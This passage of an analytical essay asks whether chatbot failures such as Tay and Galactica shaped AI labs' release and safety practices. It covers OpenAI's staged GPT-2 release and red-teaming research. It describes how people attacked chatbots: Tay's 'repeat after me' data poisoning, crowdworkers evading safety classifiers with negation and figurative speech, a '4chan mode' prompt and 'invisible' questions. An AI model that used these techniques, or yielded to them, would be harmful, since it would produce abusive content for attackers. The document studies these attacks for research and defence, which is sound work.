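Bird also said the first version of Microsoft's responsible AI standard was "not very actionable", because it told teams to make a system fair without explaining how. She said Microsoft had worked on Bing's chatbot for a long time, but "it was not fully tested until it reached the users". Both remarks admit a weakness, so they deserve more weight than the praise for Tay as a lesson. The remark about Bing also fits what Lee wrote in 2016, because Microsoft was still relying on the public to find some of the faults seven years after Tay.

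In November 2023, a year after Meta withdrew Galactica, Pineau told VentureBeat that it had been a research project with a low-key release, and that people had wrongly expected a product. She said Meta had "probably misjudged" those expectations. If she were releasing it again, she said, "we would just manage the release", which could mean anything from requiring an application form to making a quieter announcement. She was clearer about documentation, saying that Galactica had come without a responsible use guide and that Meta had since learned to provide one. Her account leaves out Meta's part in raising expectations. On launch day, LeCun had tweeted that Galactica would turn a typed prompt into a paper with references and formulas.

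Ross Taylor, first author of the Galactica paper, gave a different explanation in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced. Taylor wrote that the eight people who built the model, about a tenth of the usual number, were overstretched. He said they had "lost situational awareness" and released a demo of a base model "without checks". A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training in following instructions or turning down requests. The team had also hoped to learn what scientists would ask and use their questions in later training. Journalists asked about other things, which Taylor thought the team should have expected.

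The two accounts imply different remedies. According to Taylor, the demo already carried four disclaimers about hallucinations, and they didn't work. If he is right, a responsible use guide would probably not have saved Galactica, unless it had led Meta's own staff to test the model first. The team lacked checks and people to carry them out. Taylor's version is also more credible because he was blaming himself and his colleagues, whereas Pineau conceded only a misjudgement about how the public would react.

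The table grades each statement. Some grades are debatable, especially for cost, since an admission can also win a speaker credit for honesty.

| Date | Speaker | Lesson | Specific change? | Before the change? | Cost to the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Lee | Keep improving AI with many people, often in public | No | Yes | Yes, he admitted an oversight |
| March 2016 | Nadella | Find out why the Asian bots behave differently | No | Yes | Little |
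| September 2016 | Nadella | Resist polluted training data; perhaps try another setting first | Partly | Partly, some work was under way | Little |
| 2017 | Nadella | Foresee attacks and test for them | No | Unclear | Little |
| August 2022 | Pineau | Public demos remain necessary | No | No change announced | Some, she defended an unpopular demo |
| November 2022 | LeCun | None for Meta | No | No change announced | None intended |
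| February 2023 | Scott | Take safety and ethics seriously | No | No | None |
| February 2023 | LeCun | Open access brings abuse from critics | Yes, the form | At the same time | Little |
| August 2023 | Bird | Tay was important | No | No | None |
| November 2023 | Pineau | Manage the release and add a use guide | Yes, the guide | No | Some |
| November 2023 | Taylor | Don't show a base model without checks | Yes, but not one he said Meta had made | No | Yes |

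No statement does well on all three criteria. The early ones are vague about what would change, and companies issued the specific ones only when they made the change or afterward.

### Lessons that pull in different directions

Taylor's account and Nadella's London remarks are arguments for more testing before launch. LeCun's answer about Llama explains why access was limited. Lee in 2016 and Pineau in 2022 thought companies had to keep testing in public. In 2023, Pineau wanted better guidance for users.

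A company can't fully follow all of this advice at once. Public testing works because many strangers try things that the developers never thought of, and gated access keeps most of those strangers out. Developers can also use better warnings to justify a wider release, by saying that users knew the risks. A staged release is a possible compromise, since it lets some outsiders find faults before everyone else gets access. Lee's call for caution at each step is compatible with a staged release but doesn't require one.

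A company's claim to have learned from a failure is therefore not evidence that it became more restrictive. Microsoft could have followed Lee's lesson by putting another bot on Twitter with better filters. Scott thought Tay had prepared Microsoft to move quickly. If either was right about what Microsoft learned, Tay's failure may have led to more public releases, with more preparation.

### How much to believe

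Scott's and Bird's 2023 remarks about Tay are weak evidence, because they were vague and because saying that Microsoft had learned nothing from Tay would have made the original failure look worse. The two remarks also count as little more than one, since both speakers were senior people at Microsoft and spoke in the months when it was promoting a new chatbot.

Even sincere speakers can misremember, because people tend to remember the past in a way that explains the present. In 2016, Nadella described Tay as a research prototype whose reception had been "on some level" a shock, and his main lesson was a technical one about polluted data. By 2023, Microsoft seemed to be ahead of Google in AI, and Tay had become part of the explanation for its success. Bird also spent a year and a half at Facebook between 2017 and 2019, so she missed some of the time Microsoft was building its programme.

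Bird's account of how Microsoft's responsible AI programme began also depends on what the interviewer asks. In September 2025 the interviewer on the podcast *Pioneers of AI* asked her whether Microsoft had retired any products that fell short of its standards. She talked about facial recognition and credited Gender Shades, a study showing that such systems worked less well for dark-skinned women, with helping to spur the programme, according to the transcript in Masters of Scale's *How Microsoft is democratizing safe AI*. She didn't mention Tay in that answer. Both Tay and the study may have contributed, but neither interviewer asked her to compare them.

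By 2017 Microsoft had created the Aether Committee, an internal ethics board with members from engineering, sales and research, according to ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*. Gender Shades, published in 2018, can't have prompted the committee. Tay could have, but Natasha Crampton, who headed Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, gave a reason that would apply even without Tay: people use the technology in many sectors, so its developers need many perspectives.

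Some of what companies say about their failures is still useful evidence. Lee and Nadella spoke in 2016, before they could know which story would later suit Microsoft, and Nadella identified the kind of attack he thought had caused the trouble. He compared it with attacks on ordinary software, which leaves room for security practice as a rival explanation. But unlike Scott's and Bird's remarks, his can be tested against what Microsoft did next. If Microsoft had learned what he said it had, strangers should not have been able to corrupt its next American chatbot by talking to it, and a limited audience should probably have tried that bot before the general public did.

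## OpenAI's written reasons for staged release, 2019 to 2022

Microsoft's executives spoke mostly in hindsight when they credited Tay with shaping the company's practices. OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, published its reasons while it was making its decisions, and it wrote most about the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. If chatbot failures led labs to release models in stages, these documents should show evidence of this. Of the four failures, only Tay happened early enough to have had that effect.

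### Four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 took a few lines of text and continued them, often for several coherent paragraphs. It was not a chatbot. OpenAI trained the model in four sizes and released the smallest first.

| 2019 | Size released to everyone | Size in OpenAI's early posts | What OpenAI still held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 117 million | The three larger versions |
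| May | 355 million | 345 million | The two largest, which it shared with partners |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | The largest, which it shared with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | None of the four |

The early posts gave slightly lower parameter counts because of an error, OpenAI later explained.

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It quoted its 2018 Charter, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It also cited long-running debates in biotechnology and cybersecurity about how to publish research that others could misuse, but it didn't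 mention Tay. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it didn't mention stages and promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, explaining that each step would give people time to study the models and their effects before the next. OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest, and thought many others could already train something similar. It also considered how people were using the smallest version, how much demand there was for a bigger one, and how soon others would publish their own models.

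OpenAI gave partners the larger versions of GPT-2 early. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis at Oxford, reports that there were four partner research groups by August, and that their agreements barred them from sharing the model or using it outside the approved project. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after the model was trained further on a particular subject.

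The August release is the hardest to explain by OpenAI's stated reasons. OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. It thought a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate, and existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. OpenAI wrote that the credibility findings made it more cautious, yet it released a model more than twice the size of the last one. The most encouraging news was that other groups were also holding models back, though OpenAI had by then spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

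In November, OpenAI gave a clearer argument, that releasing the largest model seemed to add little danger because readers in Cornell's survey had found its text only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's (6.91 out of 10 versus 6.72). The 355-million version had scored 6.07, so the bigger increase came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already released in August. Other developers had also built larger models by then. OpenAI said it was releasing the largest model partly to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

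OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. But people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't watch them, and it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Middlebury's researchers had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists.

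### Where Tay appears

In OpenAI's long report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman and colleagues (2019) called Tay a "canonical example" of abuse by low-skilled actors and wrote that developers must design future products for malicious interaction. OpenAI published the report on 24 August and a revised version on 13 November, so these comments appeared at least six months after the staged-release decision they might explain.

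This shows that people at OpenAI remembered Tay, but it is weak evidence that Tay caused the staged release. In February, OpenAI was defending an unusual decision and looking for precedents. Tay was a famous case of strangers abusing a language system, and OpenAI would have lost nothing by naming it, since it was another company's failure. OpenAI instead cited its own Charter and two other fields. Someone there may still have had Tay in mind, but the omission is harder to explain if Tay was an important reason.

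Releasing smaller versions of a model first would not have fixed Tay's problem, because hostile users made Tay misbehave and could have done the same to a smaller version. With GPT-2, OpenAI instead feared that the model would work as intended for someone who wanted to flood the internet with fake news. The advice about malicious interaction fits Tay much better, but it concerns products that the public talks to, and OpenAI had no commercial product until 2020.

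Shevlane's thesis, based on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021, gives a fuller account of the decision. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said that staff had played with GPT-2 during 2018 and wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text". Colleagues told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Another interviewee mentioned misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections. In a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, OpenAI staff and others had also asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication.

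In January 2019, Google researchers described a related model and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting potential applications. Cameron and his colleagues expected Google to publish such models in the usual way, and wanted to shape the discussion first. They also saw the decision as partly symbolic. Cameron argued that researchers had to start changing their publication habits while the models were fairly harmless in order to be ready when it mattered.

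The employees do not mention a chatbot failure in this account. If another company's scandal influenced OpenAI, it was Facebook's, which involved organised disinformation rather than a bot that insulted people. The employees were interviewed afterwards, so they may have made their reasons sound clearer than they were at the time. But their account matches what OpenAI published in February 2019, before anyone knew how the release would turn out.

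OpenAI has since explained its caution in two other ways, neither of which mentions Tay. In a comment to an American government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it had been unsure whether GPT-2 would help people write phishing emails, and had released the full model after seeing no significant misuse. A year later, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI attributed its caution to an old belief that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person, would arrive suddenly. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat weak models with "outsized caution".

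Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the release, rejected this explanation. He said that "none of it" had depended on a sudden arrival, and that releasing GPT-2 in steps was an early case of the gradual approach OpenAI now recommends (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Cameron's remarks partly support both accounts. He regarded GPT-2 as practice for more dangerous models, but he expected rapid progress over several years, which doesn't require a sudden leap.

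### Critics and imitators

Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised academics' complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get media attention. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* also reported accusations of a media stunt, and noted that no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before.

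OpenAI couldn't easily answer this charge because, as Shevlane points out, a lab that calls its model newly dangerous is also claiming a breakthrough, and researchers compete for credit for breakthroughs. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, replied on Twitter that the field had yet to work out how to assess such risks and who should do it, according to The Next Web. However, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the reaction among people who worked on AI policy as largely positive, even though this model might not have been especially risky.

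A more practical objection was that withholding the model prevented others from studying it. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, without a rigorous assessment, and that independent researchers could neither check the risks nor look for ways to reduce them. The partnerships partly addressed this by producing the findings on credibility and extremism, but OpenAI had to approve each project, and everyone else had to wait for the next public version.

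Others thought the delay was pointless because anyone competent could copy the model. OpenAI had conceded in February that some researchers could, but said it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to gain time for discussion. In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. The accompanying post, *OpenGPT-2* by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. The students had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, although one of them told Shevlane that most of it was wasted and that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. Shevlane estimated that OpenAI had delayed malicious users by four to seven months.

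The lack of observed misuse may mean that the delay worked or that there was little misuse to prevent. The delay can't be the whole explanation, because by November anyone had been able to download the 774-million-parameter version for more than two months, and readers found its text almost as credible as the largest model's. Either few people wanted to use GPT-2 for propaganda, or OpenAI couldn't detect those who did.

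Several other groups also held models back. Solaiman and colleagues listed some that had taken a similar approach: the developers of the fake-news generator Grover, the companies Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and Salesforce, and students who had replicated GPT-2. Salesforce is a weaker example because it released a model slightly larger than GPT-2 in September 2019, two months before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2. It did discuss the ethics of release at length and consult the Partnership on AI, a non-profit made up of companies and other organisations.

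Shevlane found that the groups that held back their models often disagreed with OpenAI about the danger. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, thought keeping such models from researchers was more dangerous than releasing them. He sent the largest version to researchers who emailed him, but didn't publish it immediately because that might "rub people the wrong way". AI21 thought the risk of fake news was overstated but deferred to its colleagues at OpenAI. Someone at Hugging Face said it would have been unfair to release a big model first after borrowing so much from GPT-2.

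Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, had announced in June that he would publish his own replica. Clark called him and described how propagandists might use it, which gave him pause but didn't change his mind. He gave up the plan after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that works on the risks of very capable AI, made a different argument: GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless, but the field needed a norm that let cautious labs take their time. (Leahy's replica turned out to be much weaker than the original.)

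In these accounts, the groups followed OpenAI out of courtesy, to avoid controversy, or to support a norm, not because each had drawn its own lesson from a chatbot failure. One lab made a decision and others went along with it, but when several labs start holding back models in the same year, it can look as though the whole field has learned something.

### The GPT-3 waitlist

In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API for its next model, GPT-3. Other companies' software could query the model on OpenAI's servers, but people couldn't download it. The API began as a private beta, a trial for approved users. In September, OpenAI (2020) reported that it had received tens of thousands of applications for access.

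OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing GPT-3's weights. Selling access would help pay for its research. The model was so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used a downloaded copy, whereas smaller firms could afford an API. Finally, OpenAI could cut off abusive users, which is impossible once people have the weights. For this last reason it cited GPT-2, whose malicious use would have been difficult to prevent after its release.

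The business reason and the safety reason were both grounds for restricting access, so the restriction doesn't show which mattered more. Its later removal doesn't either. OpenAI (2021) credited the end of the waitlist in November 2021 to progress with its safeguards, including a free content filter, models that followed instructions better, and monitoring for misuse. But a company that wanted more customers would also have opened access as soon as it could.

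OpenAI's review of customers' products comes closest to a lesson from Tay. Before an application could go live, OpenAI asked how open-ended it was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. Tay would have been a difficult case because it talked about almost anything with anyone on Twitter. The questions fit Solaiman and colleagues' advice from the year before about designing for malicious interaction. But OpenAI introduced the review as its answer to the worries it had raised about GPT-2, and gave disinformation as the example.

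### What OpenAI learned from its own users

The API let OpenAI see much more of what people did with its models. In March 2022, after running the API for almost two years, OpenAI published its findings in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Meta had not yet released BlenderBot 3 or Galactica, so only two of the four failures, Tay and Luda, could have contributed to these lessons, and OpenAI didn't mention either of them.

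| Lesson or change | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Limit the length of generated text | Other people's cases: earlier propaganda campaigns in which people wrote long misleading texts by hand |
| Length limits do little, and short posts that promote misleading content may be a greater risk | OpenAI's own customers, in a trial of longer texts |
| Look for medical spam and racist role-play as well as disinformation | OpenAI's own users |
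| Build new safety tests | OpenAI's own experience that academic tests often missed the problems it saw in practice |
| Filter toxic text out of the training data more thoroughly | OpenAI's own mistake: it had at first treated GPT-3 as a research project rather than a product |
| Models that follow instructions and produce less harmful text also sell better | OpenAI's own customers, who preferred them |

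OpenAI traced only one safeguard, the length limit, to earlier cases outside the company, and its customers' behaviour showed that the limit had little effect on violations of its rules. Propagandists had written long articles by hand, so it was sensible to expect that a machine that wrote long articles would be especially useful to them, but OpenAI lacked evidence about how people would use this tool.

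That supports the argument Lee made after Tay and Pineau made after BlenderBot 3, that developers can't find every problem without real users. But OpenAI had limited and reviewed those users, and could cut off any of them. It said it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3. It also had a commercial interest in concluding that deployment makes models safer, because it earned its money from deployment. Its admissions are more credible than that conclusion. It acknowledged, for instance, that it had been slow to act on some misuse because it had no clear policy.

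The finding about racist role-play is the most revealing because OpenAI already knew about Tay, whose users were known for getting it to produce racist text. OpenAI's own report had treated Tay as the standard example in 2019. Yet OpenAI listed racist role-play among the misuses that had featured less prominently than propaganda campaigns in its first risk assessments, so knowing about Tay had not been enough to make users like Tay's a top concern.

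## Where chatbot red-teaming came from, as research papers and model cards record it

OpenAI hardly mentioned Tay when it explained why it released GPT-2 in stages. Chatbot researchers at Facebook, now Meta, gave Tay more attention because they wanted to test programs that strangers would try to provoke. They also recorded whose methods they borrowed, so readers can check how much Tay influenced their tests.

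If removing a paper's sentence about Tay would leave some part of the method without a stated reason, the researchers were treating Tay as grounds for a design choice. Otherwise, Tay was a passing example.

### Tests for the "Tay effect"

Tay comes closest to being a reason for a design choice in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), by Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues at Facebook and several universities. They described three ways a chatbot can do harm. It can produce harmful content itself (the "Instigator (Tay) effect"), go along with something harmful that the user has written (the "Yea-Sayer (ELIZA) effect"), or give bad advice when someone's safety is at stake, for example about mixing alcohol with a painkiller (the "Impostor effect").

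The name proves little by itself, because a harm was also named after ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that rephrased users' words as replies and caused no scandal. The tests behind the name are better evidence.

Dinan and colleagues gave each chatbot 180 inputs in each of four settings: polite small talk, ordinary Twitter posts, plainly offensive messages, and conversations in which people had deliberately tried to goad a bot. To justify including the offensive messages, they cited studies from 2005 and 2008 suggesting that about one in ten conversations with chatbots may contain abuse. They based their case for including the deliberate attacks on Tay, citing its shutdown and a 2017 analysis by Miller and colleagues, who argued that developers must expect such attacks and plan for them.

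They tested two sizes of BlenderBot, Facebook's own chatbot; DialoGPT, a Microsoft model trained on Reddit conversations; GPT-2, adapted to answer like a chatbot; and Kuki, which mostly follows hand-written rules. Three automatic tools then checked the replies. The table gives the percentage that at least one tool flagged as unsafe.

| Chatbot | Small talk | Twitter posts | Offensive messages | Deliberate attacks |
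|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 90 million parameters | 1.1 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion parameters | 2.8 | 15.0 | 28.3 | 23.3 |
| DialoGPT | 8.9 | 13.3 | 44.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-2 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 40.6 | 36.1 |
| Kuki | 6.1 | 9.4 | 26.7 | 9.4 |

Small differences mean little here, since one reply out of 180 changes a score by 0.6 points. But four of the five chatbots did better under deliberate attack than when someone was just rude to them, the opposite of what one would expect after Tay. Dinan and colleagues thought this might be because the attackers wrote more subtly. Either the chatbots missed the offensive meaning and gave harmless answers, or the tools missed offensive replies. If the tools missed them, the last column overstates how safe the chatbots were.

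The three tools certainly missed a lot. They were a list of offensive words, a classifier trained to sort messages into safe and unsafe, and Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity. They rarely agreed, and all three flagged the same reply at most 5.6 percent of the time for any chatbot in any setting. To find out why, the team ran them on 500 messages that people had already labelled.

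| Tool | Share of unsafe messages it caught | Share of its warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 7% | 94% |
| Classifier | 49% | 70% |
| Perspective API | 35% | 82% |

When the word list flagged a message, it was nearly always right, but it missed any insult made of ordinary words. The classifier caught more because its training examples covered anything unsuitable for a friendly chat with a stranger, not only toxic language. It even flagged BlenderBot for saying it preferred whiskey to wine, possibly because the stranger might be under age. A developer who wants to prevent every offensive reply would choose the classifier, while one who wants to ban abusive users without accusing innocent ones would choose the word list.

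Even the best tool missed half of the unsafe messages, so a chatbot could pass these tests and still embarrass its developer. Dinan and colleagues recommended the tests only as a first check and advised developers to read the replies themselves. The tests also cover only part of what may have gone wrong with Tay. They can detect a bot that repeats abuse, as GPT-2 did with one insult, but not one that becomes abusive after learning from thousands of users, because each input gets one reply from a model that doesn't change.

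Luda had failed six months before the paper appeared. The researchers mentioned it twice, once as another bot that hostile users could manipulate and once as an example of a privacy leak, but they based no test on it. To explain why safe release had become urgent, they cited the European Union's proposed AI law and growing public attention to responsible research.

### Paying people to provoke a chatbot

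The classifier and the deliberate attacks both came from earlier work at Facebook. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google unit, had collected these comments to study how people attack one another online, so this part of the method came from research on toxicity among humans. The team paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write offensive messages that the classifier would wrongly mark as safe. The team then retrained the classifier on those messages and repeated the process.

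The crowdworkers soon learned that swearing didn't get past the classifier. Profanity appeared in 18.2 percent of messages from people asked only to write something offensive, but in 2.6 percent of the first round of attacks and 1.2 percent of the third. The attackers relied more on negation, figures of speech and facts about the world. After three rounds, the classifier scored 67.6 out of 100 on a measure of how well it caught offensive messages and avoided false alarms. A classifier trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8.

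Dinan and colleagues mentioned Tay in their introduction only as an example of users forcing a program to produce offensive language. They took their procedure from an exercise in writing secure software, in which some people build a program and others try to break it.

A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to chatbots themselves in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. In their method, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a crowdworker talks to a chatbot for 14 turns, tries to lead it into saying something offensive, and marks each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other people check the labels. The team collected 5,784 conversations with almost 79,000 messages. About 40 percent of the messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

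They used the conversations to train a new classifier and attached it to the larger BlenderBot. The classifier checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If it found either unsafe, the bot changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics. The team then tested several versions on 180 hostile conversations kept out of the training data.

| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies under attack |
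|---|---|
| No safety classifier | 55.0% |
| With a classifier from the 2019 paper | 78.2% |
| With an improved classifier, not trained on the new conversations | 87.2% |
| With a classifier trained on the new conversations | 94.4% |

People who compared conversations from the two versions found the safest one about as engaging as the original. The safety improvement was large, but the test favoured the new classifier. The 180 conversations came from the same procedure as its training data, and their text was fixed, so nobody could adapt to the new filter. Xu and colleagues had found that crowdworkers adapt quickly, provoking more unsafe replies later in a conversation and as they completed more tasks. An attacker with a few hours to practise would probably provoke unsafe replies more than 5.6 percent of the time.

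Xu and colleagues gave Tay a bigger role than the 2019 paper did. They cited it, along with the analysis by Miller and colleagues, when they argued that any chatbot open to the public must withstand attack. They also had evidence from a 2015 study, which found almost thirty times as much profanity when people talked to the chatbot Cleverbot as when they talked to another person. That study and several others on the abuse of chatbots came out before Tay, so Xu and colleagues could have justified their method without mentioning Tay. They also presented the method as an extension of the 2019 one.

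These two papers are the best-documented link between Tay and a safeguard in a public product. BlenderBot 3's developers used the papers' two collections of attacks to train its safety classifier, which still let offensive replies through. In this case, Facebook's researchers had learned from Microsoft's failure, at least in the sense that they cited it when they designed the test.

The three papers are not independent evidence, however, because Emily Dinan worked on all of them and the later two used the same analysis of Tay.

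### Google's LaMDA

Google's researchers ran similar tests on LaMDA, a family of chatbot models, though their paper doesn't mention Tay. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how employees, volunteers and crowdworkers held about 8,000 conversations with the models to improve their safety. Some talked about whatever they liked, some raised sensitive subjects, and some tried to provoke unsafe replies. Other crowdworkers checked each reply against rules on medical and financial advice, slurs, conspiracy theories and many other topics.

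The team used these judgements to train LaMDA to rate its own draft replies and discard unsafe ones. They tested it on 1,166 hostile conversations kept out of training. Making the model bigger did little for safety by itself. The extra training helped, but LaMDA still did worse than people asked to reply safely. Most attackers found common faults and missed rare ones, which the researchers considered a weakness because rare faults can be the serious ones.

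In the main text, Thoppilan and colleagues derived LaMDA's safety rules from Google's AI Principles. They gave two precedents for adversarial testing: Google's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws, and Dynabench, a project in which people write test questions that current models get wrong. Both support the explanation that AI labs copied existing practice in software security and machine-learning research. The LaMDA team didn't discuss Tay, but they cited Xu and colleagues, whose work Tay had influenced, for the idea of a separate safety filter.

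### Two red-teaming papers from 2022

A few weeks after the LaMDA paper, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opened with Lee's admission that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight" with Tay. It repeatedly used his phrase for faults that human testers miss.

The team, mostly from DeepMind, wanted to find such faults automatically. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The chatbot, which had 280 billion parameters, gave 18,444 offensive answers to half a million questions, a rate of 3.7 percent. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to be more provocative, over 40 percent of its questions drew offensive answers. But 78 percent of its questions then contained the word "invisible", because the training had reinforced one successful approach,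 which was to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

The method's main justification is that paying people to write tests is expensive, which limits the number and variety of tests. It doesn't depend on Tay, despite the opening quotation. Lee never publicly identified the oversight, so nobody can say whether these questions would have caught it. The Facebook research mattered more in practice than Tay, because Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations.

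Later that year the AI company Anthropic published a larger study with human attackers, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). In it, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from models of three sizes. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless, but the other kinds of model showed no such trend. Anthropic's own staff could get offensive answers by asking a model to enter "4chan mode", named after a website known for racist posts, but the published data contained no attacks of this type.

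Raters also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack, much as the tools' results had differed in the tests for the Tay effect. When they rated attacks from 0 to 4, their agreement was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when they had to decide only whether an attack had succeeded.

Ganguli and colleagues named Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and LaMDA as the closest precedents for their method, and they took advice from people who protect content moderators from distress. They didn't mention Tay in the main text. To warn that someone could use Anthropic's collection of attacks to train a harmful model, they pointed to GPT-4chan, which an independent researcher trained on 4chan posts and put online in 2022. Anthropic published the collection anyway, partly because Facebook had already released a similar one.

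### Red teams in the army and in computer security

During the Cold War, American military planners had a "red team" play the Soviet side in exercises. Computer-security specialists later used the term for people hired to break into a system before criminals did. Microsoft already had red teams attacking its cloud services when it set one up for AI in 2018. It could have been reacting to Tay's failure two years earlier, but given its experience with red teams, it might well have extended the practice to AI anyway.

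Tay does appear in the security profession's records, as a case study called "Tay Poisoning" in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, maintains ATLAS, which grew out of a list that MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations published in 2020. MITRE classifies the episode as data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt the data a system learns from. It says users exploited a "repeat after me" command to fill Tay's training data with abuse.

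That matches what Nadella said in 2016 about a "corpus attack". It is good evidence that security specialists remembered Tay and considered it a security case. But the list appeared two years after Microsoft created its AI red team and includes many attacks unrelated to chatbots, so it can't show why the team exists.

OpenAI's system cards also draw more on expert testing than on any chatbot scandal. For the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, OpenAI chose testers for their knowledge of particular subjects, as Ganguli and colleagues noted. The risks they examined included harassment, misinformation and copyright. For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, and some tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks or dangerous chemicals. As with GPT-2, the danger was that people could use a capable model to do harm. Neither system card gives a chatbot failure as the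 reason for red-teaming.

The GPT-4 card cites both 2022 papers on red-teaming, so a reader can follow the references from GPT-4 to Tay in two steps, and to secure programming in one more. Citations show which work the researchers knew about, but a long enough chain of them can connect a document to almost any famous event in its field.

### Model cards

Model cards originally addressed a different concern, that a model with good average results might work badly for some groups of people. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they put online in 2018 and published in 2019. They asked developers to report results separately by characteristics such as age, gender and skin type. They gave two examples, a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores comments for toxicity.

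Timnit Gebru co-wrote both "Model Cards for Model Reporting" and Gender Shades, the study that Bird credited in her 2025 interview. A shared author is a much more direct link than a citation, and this one connects model cards to biased image software rather than to a chatbot. A model card might have warned people about Tay's weaknesses if Microsoft had known about them, but reporting results by group wouldn't have stopped the attack.

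By 2021 chatbot researchers had adopted the idea. Dinan and colleagues suggested publishing a model card with the results of any tests for harm. For a public demo they recommended a shorter notice, because people tend to skip long ones. They also suggested staged release, citing OpenAI's report on GPT-2, and sharing some models only on request. These practices did not all come from Tay, though readers could easily think so if they first met them in a paper that uses the term "Tay effect".

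### What citations leave out

Counting how often researchers mention Tay would exaggerate its influence, because authors like examples their readers already know and because, for researchers at Facebook, DeepMind and OpenAI, Tay was another company's failure. The two red-teaming papers from 2022 show how much a mention of Tay depends on presentation. Ethan Perez led the one that opens with Lee's apology, so he evidently knew about Tay. He was also an author of Anthropic's paper and, according to its list of contributions, helped significantly with its framing, but that paper made its case without Tay.

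A paper's citations may also leave out what prompted the testing. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that most organisations that red-team their systems have strong reasons to keep the results private, and that the data may reveal embarrassing details. They listed bad press among the drawbacks of publishing their own data. A company that began testing after its unreleased chatbot said something appalling would have the same reasons to leave that out of a paper and cite a bug bounty programme instead. The main text of the LaMDA paper doesn't mention Tay, but this is only weak evidence that Tay had no influence at Google, especially since it cites the paper that named a harm after Tay.

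## What the same companies released next

A research paper may leave out what prompted a company to test its chatbots, but anyone could try the company's next chatbot and see what had changed. The first release after a failure is the most useful to examine, because by the time of later releases, models, competitors and laws have changed too.

According to Lee's post, Microsoft had built filters into Tay as well as running user studies and stress tests, so finding a filter in a later Microsoft chatbot doesn't show that the company changed anything. It matters more whether the later chatbots still learned from strangers and answered them in public, because those two features had let users turn Tay into a scandal.

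### Zo

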